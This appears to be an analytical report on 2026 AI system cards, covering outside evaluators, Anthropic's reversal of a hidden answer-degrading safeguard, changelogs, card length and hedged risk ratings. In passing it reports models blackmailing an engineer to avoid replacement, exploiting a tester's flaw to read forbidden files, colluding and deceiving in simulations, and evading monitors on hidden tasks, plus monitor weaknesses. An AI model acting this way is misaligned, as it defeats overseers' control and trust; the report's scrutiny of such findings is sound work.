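Critics compared OpenAI's arrangements with what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and can choose which employees they speak to. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main points rest on the published terms.

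In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reached a milder version of the same conclusion. He welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners, but wrote that the agreements did not amount to employee-level access. He also noticed that OpenAI tied them to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, which was much stronger. OpenAI can therefore plausibly claim to have kept the accord while falling short of the pledge.

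Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't determine who is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, even in an interview that OpenAI has approved.

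Evaluators with more access may still lack the time to review everything they are given. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they had six days in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A team with four months should do better, but a large training run will also produce far more material than six people can read.

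### Have the pledges reached the cards?

So far, the pledges have affected contracts more than system cards. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic, and Apollo Research plans two reports on OpenAI, one on what training encourages models to do and the other on tests, internal use and detection. The published terms don't require either developer to include the findings in a system card.

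A separate report may be better for readers than a longer external section in the card, since the evaluator chooses the wording. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a company's financial statements, which the company prepares and an independent auditor then checks. On that model, the auditor's opinion should be a separate document. But someone who reads only the card may never learn that an evaluator disagreed with it. Adding a link to the report and a sentence on the main disagreement would prevent that.

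Critics of the cards were only partly responsible for these arrangements. Brundage and colleagues asked in January 2026 for deep access and independent publication, and METR's agreement with Anthropic included both nine months later. But the companies made their pledges only after the Hugging Face incident, and after researchers had left Anthropic and publicly voiced their fears about AI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links OpenAI's announcement to political pressure, including a lawsuit by California over a series of incidents. The earlier criticism probably influenced the terms more than the decision to invite evaluators in, because METR and others already had detailed proposals when the companies suddenly needed them.

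Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI will end in about March 2027. A card OpenAI publishes before then can describe the arrangement but is unlikely to contain the full results.

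## What happens when readers object to a published card?

Embedded evaluators can object to a card before it is published. Ordinary readers see the card only afterwards, and most of their complaints have led to slow or uncertain changes. The main exception came in June 2026, when readers objected to a passage in the Claude Fable 5 system card. Within two days, Anthropic had apologised, revised the card and promised to change the product. The case is also some of the best evidence for the defensive account, because Anthropic was criticised over something it had chosen to disclose.

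### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of the same model. Mythos 5 was for a small number of vetted partners, while Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request on a topic such as cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user could see the switch.

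A different kind of safeguard applied to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026) quoted the original passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, a post on his software blog. Anthropic had written that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

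Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still be large, depending on their share of traffic. The safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of their requests if they sent 0.1% of all traffic between them, but only about 1% if they were heavy users who sent 3%.

In *System Card*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter quoted the passage 52 minutes after someone had posted the card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported a major backlash within hours of the release. The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety and a former employee, Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led the company's work on an AI scientist.

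The critics had two separate complaints. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Making the safeguard visible would address Lambert's objection but not Howard's.

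Anthropic announced the next day, 10 June, that it would make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by, for example, rewording a question about chip design until the notice stops appearing, which shows them where the limit is. The company then has to make the safeguard more robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard gives no such signal, so Anthropic could target it narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false positives (harmless requests caught by mistake). The company called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

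In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted that this was the real reason but thought Anthropic should have known better. Users who can't tell when the safeguard is active have to wonder about every strange answer. He argued that visibly switching to Opus 4.8 in ten times as many cases would have been less disruptive. This seems right, since a low false-positive rate reassures only people who believe the company's figure. He noticed many people on Twitter confidently claiming that the true rate was much higher.

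### Had Anthropic disclosed it?

Some press reports misdescribed the restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* states that it "wasn't disclosed in the model's documentation" and that researchers found Fable 5 quietly sending requests to a lesser model. The original passage in the card contradicts both claims, since Anthropic described the restriction there on the day of release and wrote that Fable 5 would not switch to another model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, correctly traced the story to the card but also wrote that the program would default to a less capable model.

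A fairer complaint is that the disclosure was hard to find. Goldman and Mowshowitz both called the paragraph "buried". It was in the introduction, in a section called "Novel safeguards" that starts on page 13 of the revised card, so anyone reading from the beginning would have reached it fairly soon. But the executive summary mentions only the safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also refers readers to its launch announcement for the reasoning behind the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity classifiers, but not for this one.

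Even a prominent paragraph in the system card would not have helped most users, because few people read a system card before asking for help with code, and someone who receives a weakened answer needs to know about it then. According to the fuller quotation on Mowshowitz's own site, Anthropic had also written that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests" while these measures were active, which is hard to reconcile with a measure designed to make some of the help worse.

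### What changed in the product and the card

Anthropic kept the restriction but changed how it works. Its apps now send flagged requests to the latest Opus model and show the user which model handled them. Its main interface for programmers blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, though developers can opt in to an automatic fallback. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

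The new version probably catches more innocent requests. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The change therefore gave the critics visibility but somewhat reduced access, as Anthropic had originally predicted.

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. The new text about apps says that "the user is notified which model their query was routed through". Anthropic also removed the list of hidden techniques and the estimate of affected traffic. Removing them was reasonable, since both described a safeguard the company was replacing. The revised section shows how the new safeguard behaves but has no new estimate, so readers know less than before about how often it is triggered.

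The changelog at the front of the card records that Anthropic changed the safeguard's behaviour and lists the sections it edited. It omits that the earlier safeguard was invisible, which was the main reason for the complaints. A later section, on the model's welfare, still briefly describes the original version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", but a reader could easily miss what that meant for users. The changelog page links to a post by Anthropic's developer account, but the old wording is easier to find in the blog posts that quoted it, including Lambert's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* on Interconnects.

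According to the welfare section, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with what Anthropic calls "apparent distress". The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress. Anthropic kept this account when it replaced the safeguard and noted that decision in the changelog, whereas a company concerned only with its image would probably have deleted it.

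One deletion is harder to assess because the changelog gives only the subject of the removed footnote, the alignment of models under the earlier safeguard. Anthropic said the footnote was no longer relevant. It came from a discussion of the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Mowshowitz pointed out that worrying about this risk is in tension with restricting the model's help with the same kind of research, and the footnote may have addressed that tension.

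The company's public reasons also differ slightly from the ones in the card. In the revised section, Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up other developers who may lack adequate safeguards. A spokesperson also cited national security to Quiroz-Gutierrez, saying the company didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. The revised section doesn't mention foreign adversaries. Both reasons may be sincere, but a reader judging whether the restriction is too broad would want them in the same place.

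### The next Fable card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, is another place to look for signs that critics changed the company's habits. The contents page no longer lists a section on novel safeguards. The introduction refers to safeguards in "high-risk, dual-use domains of knowledge" and gives biology and cybersecurity as examples. A reader can't tell from these opening pages whether Anthropic has kept, narrowed or abandoned the restriction on frontier AI development.

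The section may have been removed in routine editing, since a safeguard introduced in June is no longer new in September, or out of caution about a subject that had caused trouble. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that the introduction had "no meaningful changes". He may have been comparing it with the card for Opus 5, which came out in between. But if even a regular reviewer can miss the removal, removing a passage is much less risky for a developer than adding one.

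The rest of the card's opening does not suggest that Anthropic had become more secretive in general. In the executive summary, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models and had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and wrote that it was reporting it "for transparency".

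### What changelogs reveal about corrections

Changelogs are useful because a developer writes them at the time and has to be fairly specific, but they rarely identify who noticed a mistake. The table sorts the items in three of Anthropic's changelogs. The earliest comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company published on 7 April and corrected a day later. The other two come from the Fable 5 card, whose latest entries appear in Anthropic's revision of 25 June.

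| Changelog | Clerical | Factual | Involving an outside evaluator | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 8 April | 2: typos in model names; a clearer name for an internal index | 1: a quotation that came from a different model | 1: findings by Eleos AI Research | 0 |
| Fable 5, 11 June | 3: figure labels, spelling, formatting | 2: the description of a figure; a test setting | 1: credit to CAIS for its part in a virology test | 1: the safeguard on frontier AI development |
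| Fable 5, 25 June | 1: a broken link | 2: the level of alignment risk in the summary; how a test was graded | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Only one of the 14 items records a change of policy. Most are mistakes anyone might make in a document of several hundred pages. Sorting them involves some judgement, because a wrong label on a figure could count as a factual error, but moving an item or two would not change the general picture.

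The correction about Eleos is important, though it takes up only one line of the changelog. Eleos, an outside organization, had assessed the model's welfare, and Anthropic corrected its summary of the findings in two places to match the latest version of the Eleos report. Anthropic had probably worked from an earlier draft. Eleos may have asked for the correction, or Anthropic may have noticed the difference itself. The changelog doesn't explain what was wrong, so readers can't tell whether the first version had made the findings sound better or worse. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by letting Eleos check the summary before publication.

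Anthropic had described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, one of its image-based tests, but the published scores came from runs without that change. An outsider who tried to repeat the test from the description might have got a different score and blamed the model or their own set-up.

Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. The 11 June revision already used "very low" in the main text, and Mowshowitz had used the same label in his review. The change could look suspicious because it makes the model sound safer, but it mattered in September, when Anthropic raised its assessment for Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Without the correction, someone comparing the two summaries would have seen "low" both times and missed the increase.

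Other developers also correct their cards, as SpaceXAI's changelog for Grok 4.6 showed. Google DeepMind's list of cards gives dates, but readers can learn from a date only that a card may need another look, not what changed. It is less clear whether Google and OpenAI list individual corrections as Anthropic does, so these examples don't establish that Anthropic is unusually open.

### Does backlash discourage disclosure?

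The Fable 5 reversal is the clearest case so far of uninvited critics changing a card. Anthropic acknowledged the mistake and, within two days, made the change that many critics wanted. It kept the restriction itself, which it had its own reasons to want. Without the critics, it is hard to explain why Anthropic abandoned a design it had just finished building.

But another developer could conclude from the case that disclosing a safeguard invites criticism. Anthropic had described this one openly, and critics used the description against it. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Anthropic didn't get full credit for its honesty, since Engadget told readers that the company had disclosed nothing.

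Whether silence would have been better for the company depends on how likely people are to discover the restriction and how much worse the reaction would then be. If discovery would do five times as much damage as disclosure, a company that cared only about its reputation would do better to keep quiet when the chance of discovery was below 20%. If discovery would do only twice as much damage, that threshold would rise to 50%.

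The usual reply is that people find out anyway, and there is some evidence for this. Goldman recalls that earlier in 2026 Anthropic faced many complaints after it quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, in ways that developers said made it worse. The safeguard in Fable 5 would have affected far fewer people, and a weakened answer can look like an ordinary bad one. But the people affected would have included AI developers, who are unusually good at measuring model performance. Employees also know about such restrictions and can leak them.

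A weakness of the reply is that the public only hears about restrictions that somebody discovers. Mowshowitz claims that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, for instance by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. If he is right, plenty of hidden restrictions have caused no scandal. Most of these are milder than the one in Fable 5, though, because users broadly expect a company to keep its product away from such material, but few would expect it to deliberately give them worse help with legitimate work.

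A developer can also make the restriction visible from the start, so that it has nothing embarrassing to disclose. Critics were angry that Anthropic had hidden the safeguard, and its similar but visible restrictions on biology and cybersecurity caused much less of this anger. But as Anthropic explained, a visible safeguard takes longer to build and catches more innocent users, so a company in a hurry might still prefer to hide the safeguard and leave it out of the card.

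Public statements don't settle which lesson developers have learned. Anthropic said that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why". As with cuts to a card, though, a company is unlikely to admit that criticism made it disclose less. Later cards can't fully settle the question either. If no developer announces another hidden safeguard, they may have stopped using them or just stopped mentioning them.

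Evidence from other kinds of bad news is somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI published its unwelcome finding about Astra's reasoning three months after the Fable 5 backlash, by which time it could have learned from Anthropic's experience. But a test result differs from a secret restriction because the company can present it as a discovery rather than something it chose to do to its customers.

A developer has less reason to admit a mistake if critics treat it the same whether it corrects the mistake in two days or defends it for months. Mowshowitz called the speed of Anthropic's reversal "A+ work" and complained about people who intended to hold the mistake against the company indefinitely. Some distrust is still reasonable, since outsiders can't easily check that a hidden safeguard is gone.

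## Are the cards longer and more hedged, and is that defensive?

Critics called the disputed passage in the Fable 5 card "buried", which is plausible given the card's 319 pages. Anthropic's cards have grown a great deal since early 2025. OpenAI's have grown far less, although some of the same reviewers read both. Most of what Anthropic added is new testing, and much of that measures how useful the model is rather than how dangerous it is. It is harder to tell whether the wording has become more cautious, because the evidence consists of examples that conflict.

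### How long the cards are

The page counts in the table come from the documents' contents lists and from people who wrote about them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Willison put its card at 120 pages and called it nearly three times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, so the earlier card must have had a little over 40. Three more counts come from small sites: dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. OpenAI now publishes its cards as web pages without page numbers, so the figure for GPT-6 Astra is a word count from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a site that turns system cards into trading cards.

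| Developer | Card | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 60 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A little over 40 pages |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | April 2025 | 6 or 8 pages, depending on who counted |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 120 pages, later 124 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 pages |
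| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 319 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 210 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 28,000 words |

Anthropic's cards became more than seven times as long in 16 months, then shrank by a third in three months. At 300 to 400 words a page, OpenAI's Astra card would fill 70 to 93 pages, making it at most about 50% longer than the GPT-4 card from three and a half years earlier. The Astra card's length also depends on when it is measured, because OpenAI added an appendix on a new line of agents almost four weeks after the release.

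If criticism reliably made cards longer, these two companies' cards should be closer in length. Journalists and bloggers go through both companies' cards, and the Fable 5.1 and Astra cards came out within two days of each other.

Google fits this pattern even less well. In 2025 critics complained that its Gemini 2.5 Pro card was thin. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents and found the later Gemini 3 Pro card still short and "deliberately summary-like". Google had put most of the argument in its separate safety framework report, with a supplement on methods. Samadi thinks such a set of documents may even be clearer than one long report if readers have a stable route through it, but it becomes a problem when people share the card alone.

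Meta drew the same complaint about Llama 4 but, unlike Google, expanded its reporting. Samadi calls its 2026 report on a newer model, Muse Spark, the most expansive single document of the eight, a group that includes the 124-page Opus 4 card. Criticism may well have contributed, but California's reporting law had also come into force since Llama 4. Both companies faced the criticism and the law, so neither can explain the difference between them unless their own preferences also played a part.

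### What fills the pages

The jump in length in May 2025 came mostly from new subjects. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it was including, for the first time, a detailed assessment of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and an assessment of the model's welfare. The two assessments take up 52 pages, nearly two-thirds of the growth since the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card. The disputes over other companies' cards that spring were about lateness and missing results on dangerous capabilities. Nobody in them asked for a chapter on welfare, so Anthropic's own research interests are the more likely cause.

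The next table compares three Anthropic cards by subject. Anthropic has moved some topics between chapters, so the rows combine chapters that cover the same subject. "Cheating" refers to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without really doing it.

| Pages on | Opus 4, May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, honesty and cheating | 43 | 74 | 49 |
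| Weapons, hacking and automated research | 37 | 39 | 45 |
| Model welfare | 22 | 9 | 27 |
| Harmful requests, child safety and bias | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| Misuse of agents and attacks on them | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| General capabilities | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Summary, contents, introduction and appendix | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Total | 124 | 147 | 210 |

The alignment assessment fills 65 of the 147 pages in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Of those, 26 describe attempts to understand the model by examining its internal activity, which is more pages than any other chapter has in total. The equivalent section in the Fable 5.1 card takes about four pages. A company writing mainly to satisfy critics would have little reason to expand and then shrink a technical subject like this. It seems more likely that researchers wrote at length about the work when it was new to them and more briefly once it was routine.

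The system card grew by 86 pages between Opus 4 and Fable 5.1, and the chapter on general capabilities accounts for 40 of them. Anthropic had described the Opus 4 card as mainly about safety testing. The Fable 5.1 chapter reports scores on programming, office work, legal tasks and much else. Some of this matters for risk, since a model that is better at biology may also be more dangerous, but most of it helps customers decide whether to buy the model. Neither account of how criticism affected the cards predicts this kind of growth.

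There isn't much padding either. Anthropic's introduction shrank from five pages to three, whereas defensive writing would have filled the extra pages with background and repetition. The company does reuse some text, such as the description of its web crawler, which is nearly the same in the cards for Opus 4, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but takes up less than half a page. The blogger kingjinsight described the Opus 4.7 card as nine separate studies bound together, each with its own methods, outside checks and transcripts of failures. That description is generous, but it fits the contents lists better than calling the extra pages filler.

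The law probably accounts for some of the added pages. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic uses tiers from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to show how it complies with Californian and EU rules, to assess the model's ability to hack and to run online influence campaigns. The hacking chapter is 14 pages long, but Anthropic had already written about seven pages on hacking in the Opus 4 card, before either set of rules applied, so the law can explain only part of the increase.

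The 210-page card is quicker to read than the 319-page one, but it is harder to check on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic now puts its full argument about risk in a periodic risk report and uses the card to describe what has changed since, which avoids repeating the argument with every release. But it redacted many of its measures of this speedup from the public version of the August report. It also wrote in the Fable 5.1 card that it would "not quote specific examples" of the model falling short of human researchers, although in the June card it had promised readers concrete shortcomings.

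### Too long, and too short

Readers have complained about both long and short cards. Samadi warns that length "can create its own opacity" and that the Muse Spark report is so comprehensive that readers may feel confident before they have understood its limits. The title of the dave.engineer post, which refers to "surprises hidden" in 150 pages, makes a similar point.

If developers use length to hide bad news, though, it doesn't work very well when the news is vivid. Page 28 of the Opus 4 card describes a test in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail him. Willison wrote about this within days and noted that it had already made headlines. The Opus 4.6 card is 212 pages long, and ypyl's short list of highlights includes price collusion and deception by the model in a simulated business. Someone found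 the disputed Fable 5 passage in under an hour. A flawed test of laboratory skills on page 150 is much more likely to go unnoticed, and these cases can't show how many such problems there are, because nobody writes about the ones that everyone missed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published on 23 April 2026, is the best example of a card criticized for being too short. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI "does not drop the giant doorstops" that Anthropic does, and he found its card "stingy" compared with the two Anthropic cards he had just read. He doubted that the card's tests would catch a new alignment problem or a new dangerous capability, and said he was relying largely on how people were reacting to the model.

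Some of his specific objections are strong:

- OpenAI described its test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, in two sentences. The model's score fell from 99.8% to 96.3%, so its failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, and OpenAI did not discuss why. The Fable 5.1 card has nine pages on the same threat.
- In many comparisons OpenAI showed that GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses much more computing power per answer, did far better than GPT-5.5. It left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers can't tell how much the Pro version had improved.
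- OpenAI graded misbehaviour by its coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4 without explaining what a 3 looks like.

But the card also includes an unflattering result that a company concerned only with protecting itself could easily have cut. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for misbehaviour when its staff use coding agents. The monitor gave the right severity level 69% of the time on 63 borderline transcripts, compared with 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that people had rated as severity 3. (Mowshowitz read the 97.6% as 20 successes out of 21, but OpenAI had run each transcript ten times, so it was about 205 out of 210.)

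OpenAI then removed each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test whether it could detect misbehaviour its instructions didn't describe. Fewer than half of the severity 3 cases still received a 3, and OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. About 95% of the cases received at least a 2, and OpenAI said it was developing ways to pass unusual cases at lower levels to reviewers. The card reports all this in three paragraphs, so a short card can be candid, though Mowshowitz is right that it gives outsiders less to examine.

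He suggested that every company should run every test that any of them runs, which would make the companies easier to compare but all the cards longer. He also thought an important paragraph of the Fable 5 card was buried. These views are compatible, since a reader can want the main findings first, followed by the evidence for them. OpenAI's Astra card comes close to this by opening with a numbered list of the most important things to know about the launch's safety. OpenAI has not linked the list to anyone's complaint, and opening summaries are too common to count as evidence of influence.

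### Two kinds of hedge

A hedge helps readers when it gives a reason for the doubt and the author would drop or change it if the evidence changed. If it has no particular reason behind it and would fit any result, it may only protect the author.

In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content. It took real conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply, and had software label the results. OpenAI warned that the method was experimental and gave evidence for that warning. When it applied the same procedure to GPT-5.4, the rates differed from those it had seen in actual use. Readers can use that difference to judge how far to trust the estimate. If OpenAI improved the method, the difference would shrink and the warning would become unnecessary.

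OpenAI also wrote of another set of scores that "evals are subject to some variation". That is true of any test, and without a figure for the variation, it doesn't help a reader decide whether a two-point fall means anything. Anthropic handled this better in the Opus 4 card, which gave the share of harmless responses as 98.43%, plus or minus 0.30%.

Giving a reason for a hedge doesn't always make it trustworthy. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor. OpenAI said this might be a false alarm caused by the software that strips personal details from conversations, and promised to investigate. That explanation is specific and testable, but Mowshowitz objected that a company without time to investigate a flaw in its test has to assume the worst until it does. He has a point, since OpenAI could have treated the increase as real until it had investigated.

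In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range for its second, more serious tier in a test of influence campaigns. It classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but if simulated targets make a high score inconclusive, the same hedge would apply to any high score, and the test could only ever provide reassurance.

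A hedge is also less likely to be defensive if the doubt changed what the company did. Samadi praises the Opus 4 card for making uncertainty part of the release decision, whereas many AI documents mention it only at the end of a section. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it applied them. A company that hedged only to avoid blame would not normally take on that burden.

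None of this shows that hedging has increased, since that claim rests on examples chosen because they are interesting and not on a systematic count. A simple count of words such as "may" and "likely" would mislead, because a longer card can contain more of them even if it hedges less per page. If one card has 240 hedges in 120 pages and a later one has 480 in 320, the number has doubled but the rate has fallen from 2 a page to 1.5. A good count would also have to separate useful hedges from empty ones, which requires judging each sentence.

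There is even some evidence that hedging has decreased. Samadi notes that OpenAI admitted in the GPT-4 card that its safeguards were "limited and brittle in some cases", and thinks the scorecards in later documents sometimes lack this humility. A scorecard reduces a long assessment to a word such as "medium", which people tend to remember longer than the reasoning behind it. In the o1 card, however, OpenAI warned that its tests set only a lower limit on the danger, because better prompting or longer attempts might reveal more. Samadi considers such caveats a sign of discipline rather than weakness.

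People outside the companies hedge too. In the September card, Anthropic printed METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 at length. METR wrote that it "currently" suspected the model's strengths were not enough to automate AI research fully, and that the model was "likely" unable to fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, had access to the model for ten business days, and ran only a few tests itself. It has much less reason than Anthropic to protect the model's reputation, so its wording suggests that this much caution is normal when the evidence is limited.

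### OpenAI's conclusions

Comparing a company's conclusions about successive models is a better test than looking at single sentences. OpenAI's statements on hacking became less hedged as its findings became more worrying. It gave its first High rating to GPT-5.3-Codex. In April 2026 it also rated GPT-5.5 High and said plainly that the model did not meet the next threshold, Critical. Roughly, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

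In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, citing test results from the previous few days and the views of experts. Before the release, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would initially get the most advanced hacking functions. OpenAI dropped the hedge on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" and explains what this means.

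This hedge was useful. OpenAI added it when the evidence became unclear, took precautions as a result, and replaced it with a flat statement within a month. If the hedge were defensive, we would expect OpenAI to have kept "cannot rule out" for as long as possible, since the phrase commits the company to less. However, "Critical" also tells customers the model is extremely powerful, so the admission was less damaging than an admission of dishonesty would be.

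Anthropic had reached a different verdict on its own model two days earlier, placing Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers for hacking while saying the model was getting closer to the upper one. The upper tier requires fully autonomous operations and new methods of attack, and Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to see" such methods. That phrase is weaker than it sounds, because what the company saw depends on how hard it looked. Anthropic still added protections beyond those it thought the lower tier required, so the label matters less in practice.

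OpenAI's biology rating has been too coarse to show considerable changes between its models. In August 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In April 2026, it rated GPT-5.5 High too. GPT-5.5 scored 50% on TroubleshootingBench, the test of laboratory skills that OpenAI introduced for gpt-oss, compared with 36% for both GPT-5.4 and the human experts. On ProtocolQA, it did worse than its predecessor.

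### Anthropic's conclusions

Anthropic's 2025 cards measure chemical and biological risk by AI Safety Level, while the recent cards use two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The wording for Opus 4.5 comes from Mowshowitz's review, *Claude Opus 4.5*.

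| Model | Conclusion | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not "clearly rule out" that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards; ruled out ASL-4 | Applied ASL-3 as a precaution |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Still ASL-3, but "a non-trivial decision" | Made preparations for ASL-4 a priority |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Below CB-2, but "a much less clear" judgement than before | Restricted the public version's help with advanced biology |
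| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Kept the same restrictions |

Up to June, the cards expressed more doubt as the models became more capable, as we would expect if the hedges are sincere. In May, Anthropic could base its overall conclusion about Opus 4.8 on the fact that it already had a more capable model. It couldn't do that for Mythos 5, the most capable model it had ever trained, so more caution was also to be expected for that reason.

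Anthropic sounded more confident in September, although it considered Mythos 5.1 slightly more capable in this area than Mythos 5. The June summary warned that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and the September summary has no such warning. Some new evidence supports the calmer tone. Biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 no more helpful than Mythos 5 and gave it a median score of 2 out of 4. They and other testers also found mistakes that only a specialist would catch, including dose figures that turned out to be guesses.

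Other evidence points the opposite way. Anthropic had five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three did not. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists' teams, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organisers that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise in this case. Five teams are too few to prove much, and defending a crop is different from designing a weapon. But CB-2 is about replacing rare experts, so the result should have made Anthropic less sure.

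One sentence on CB-1 comes close to an empty hedge. Anthropic wrote in June, and repeated unchanged in September, that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". The sentence refers to "a model" rather than the one being released, so readers learn nothing from it about either model. It does little harm, because Anthropic treats both models as having passed.

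The other series of conclusions concerns alignment risk, the danger that the model itself acts harmfully. In June, Anthropic called this risk very low for Mythos 5, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. On 30 June it also called the risk "very low" for Sonnet 5, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In July it found no new alignment concerns in Opus 5. The comparisons for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 suggested that risk had risen, although Anthropic still called it very low.

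Anthropic first raised the label to "low" in its August risk report, after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. It believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", but decided that the incidents had made those arguments less reliable. This is one of the hardest hedges in these cards to explain as self-protection, because Anthropic had arguments for the more convenient rating.

The tests of covert behaviour had less to do with the change. In one of them, a model tries to carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time when it could not reason at length first, and 13.9% when it could. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both conditions, but against an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at escaping its current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was deployed. Anthropic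 published the figures, so readers can see that 22% is clearly worse than 15% and may disagree with that conclusion.

The rating itself is harder to dispute. In the section of the card that sets it, Anthropic gives no probability for "low" or "very low", no condition for lowering the rating again, and no new safeguard tied to the increase. The immediate effect of the increase was a changed word in the summary, whereas Anthropic's uncertainty about Opus 4 in May 2025 had led to stronger protections.

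## What has been left out or played down, and did criticism cause it?

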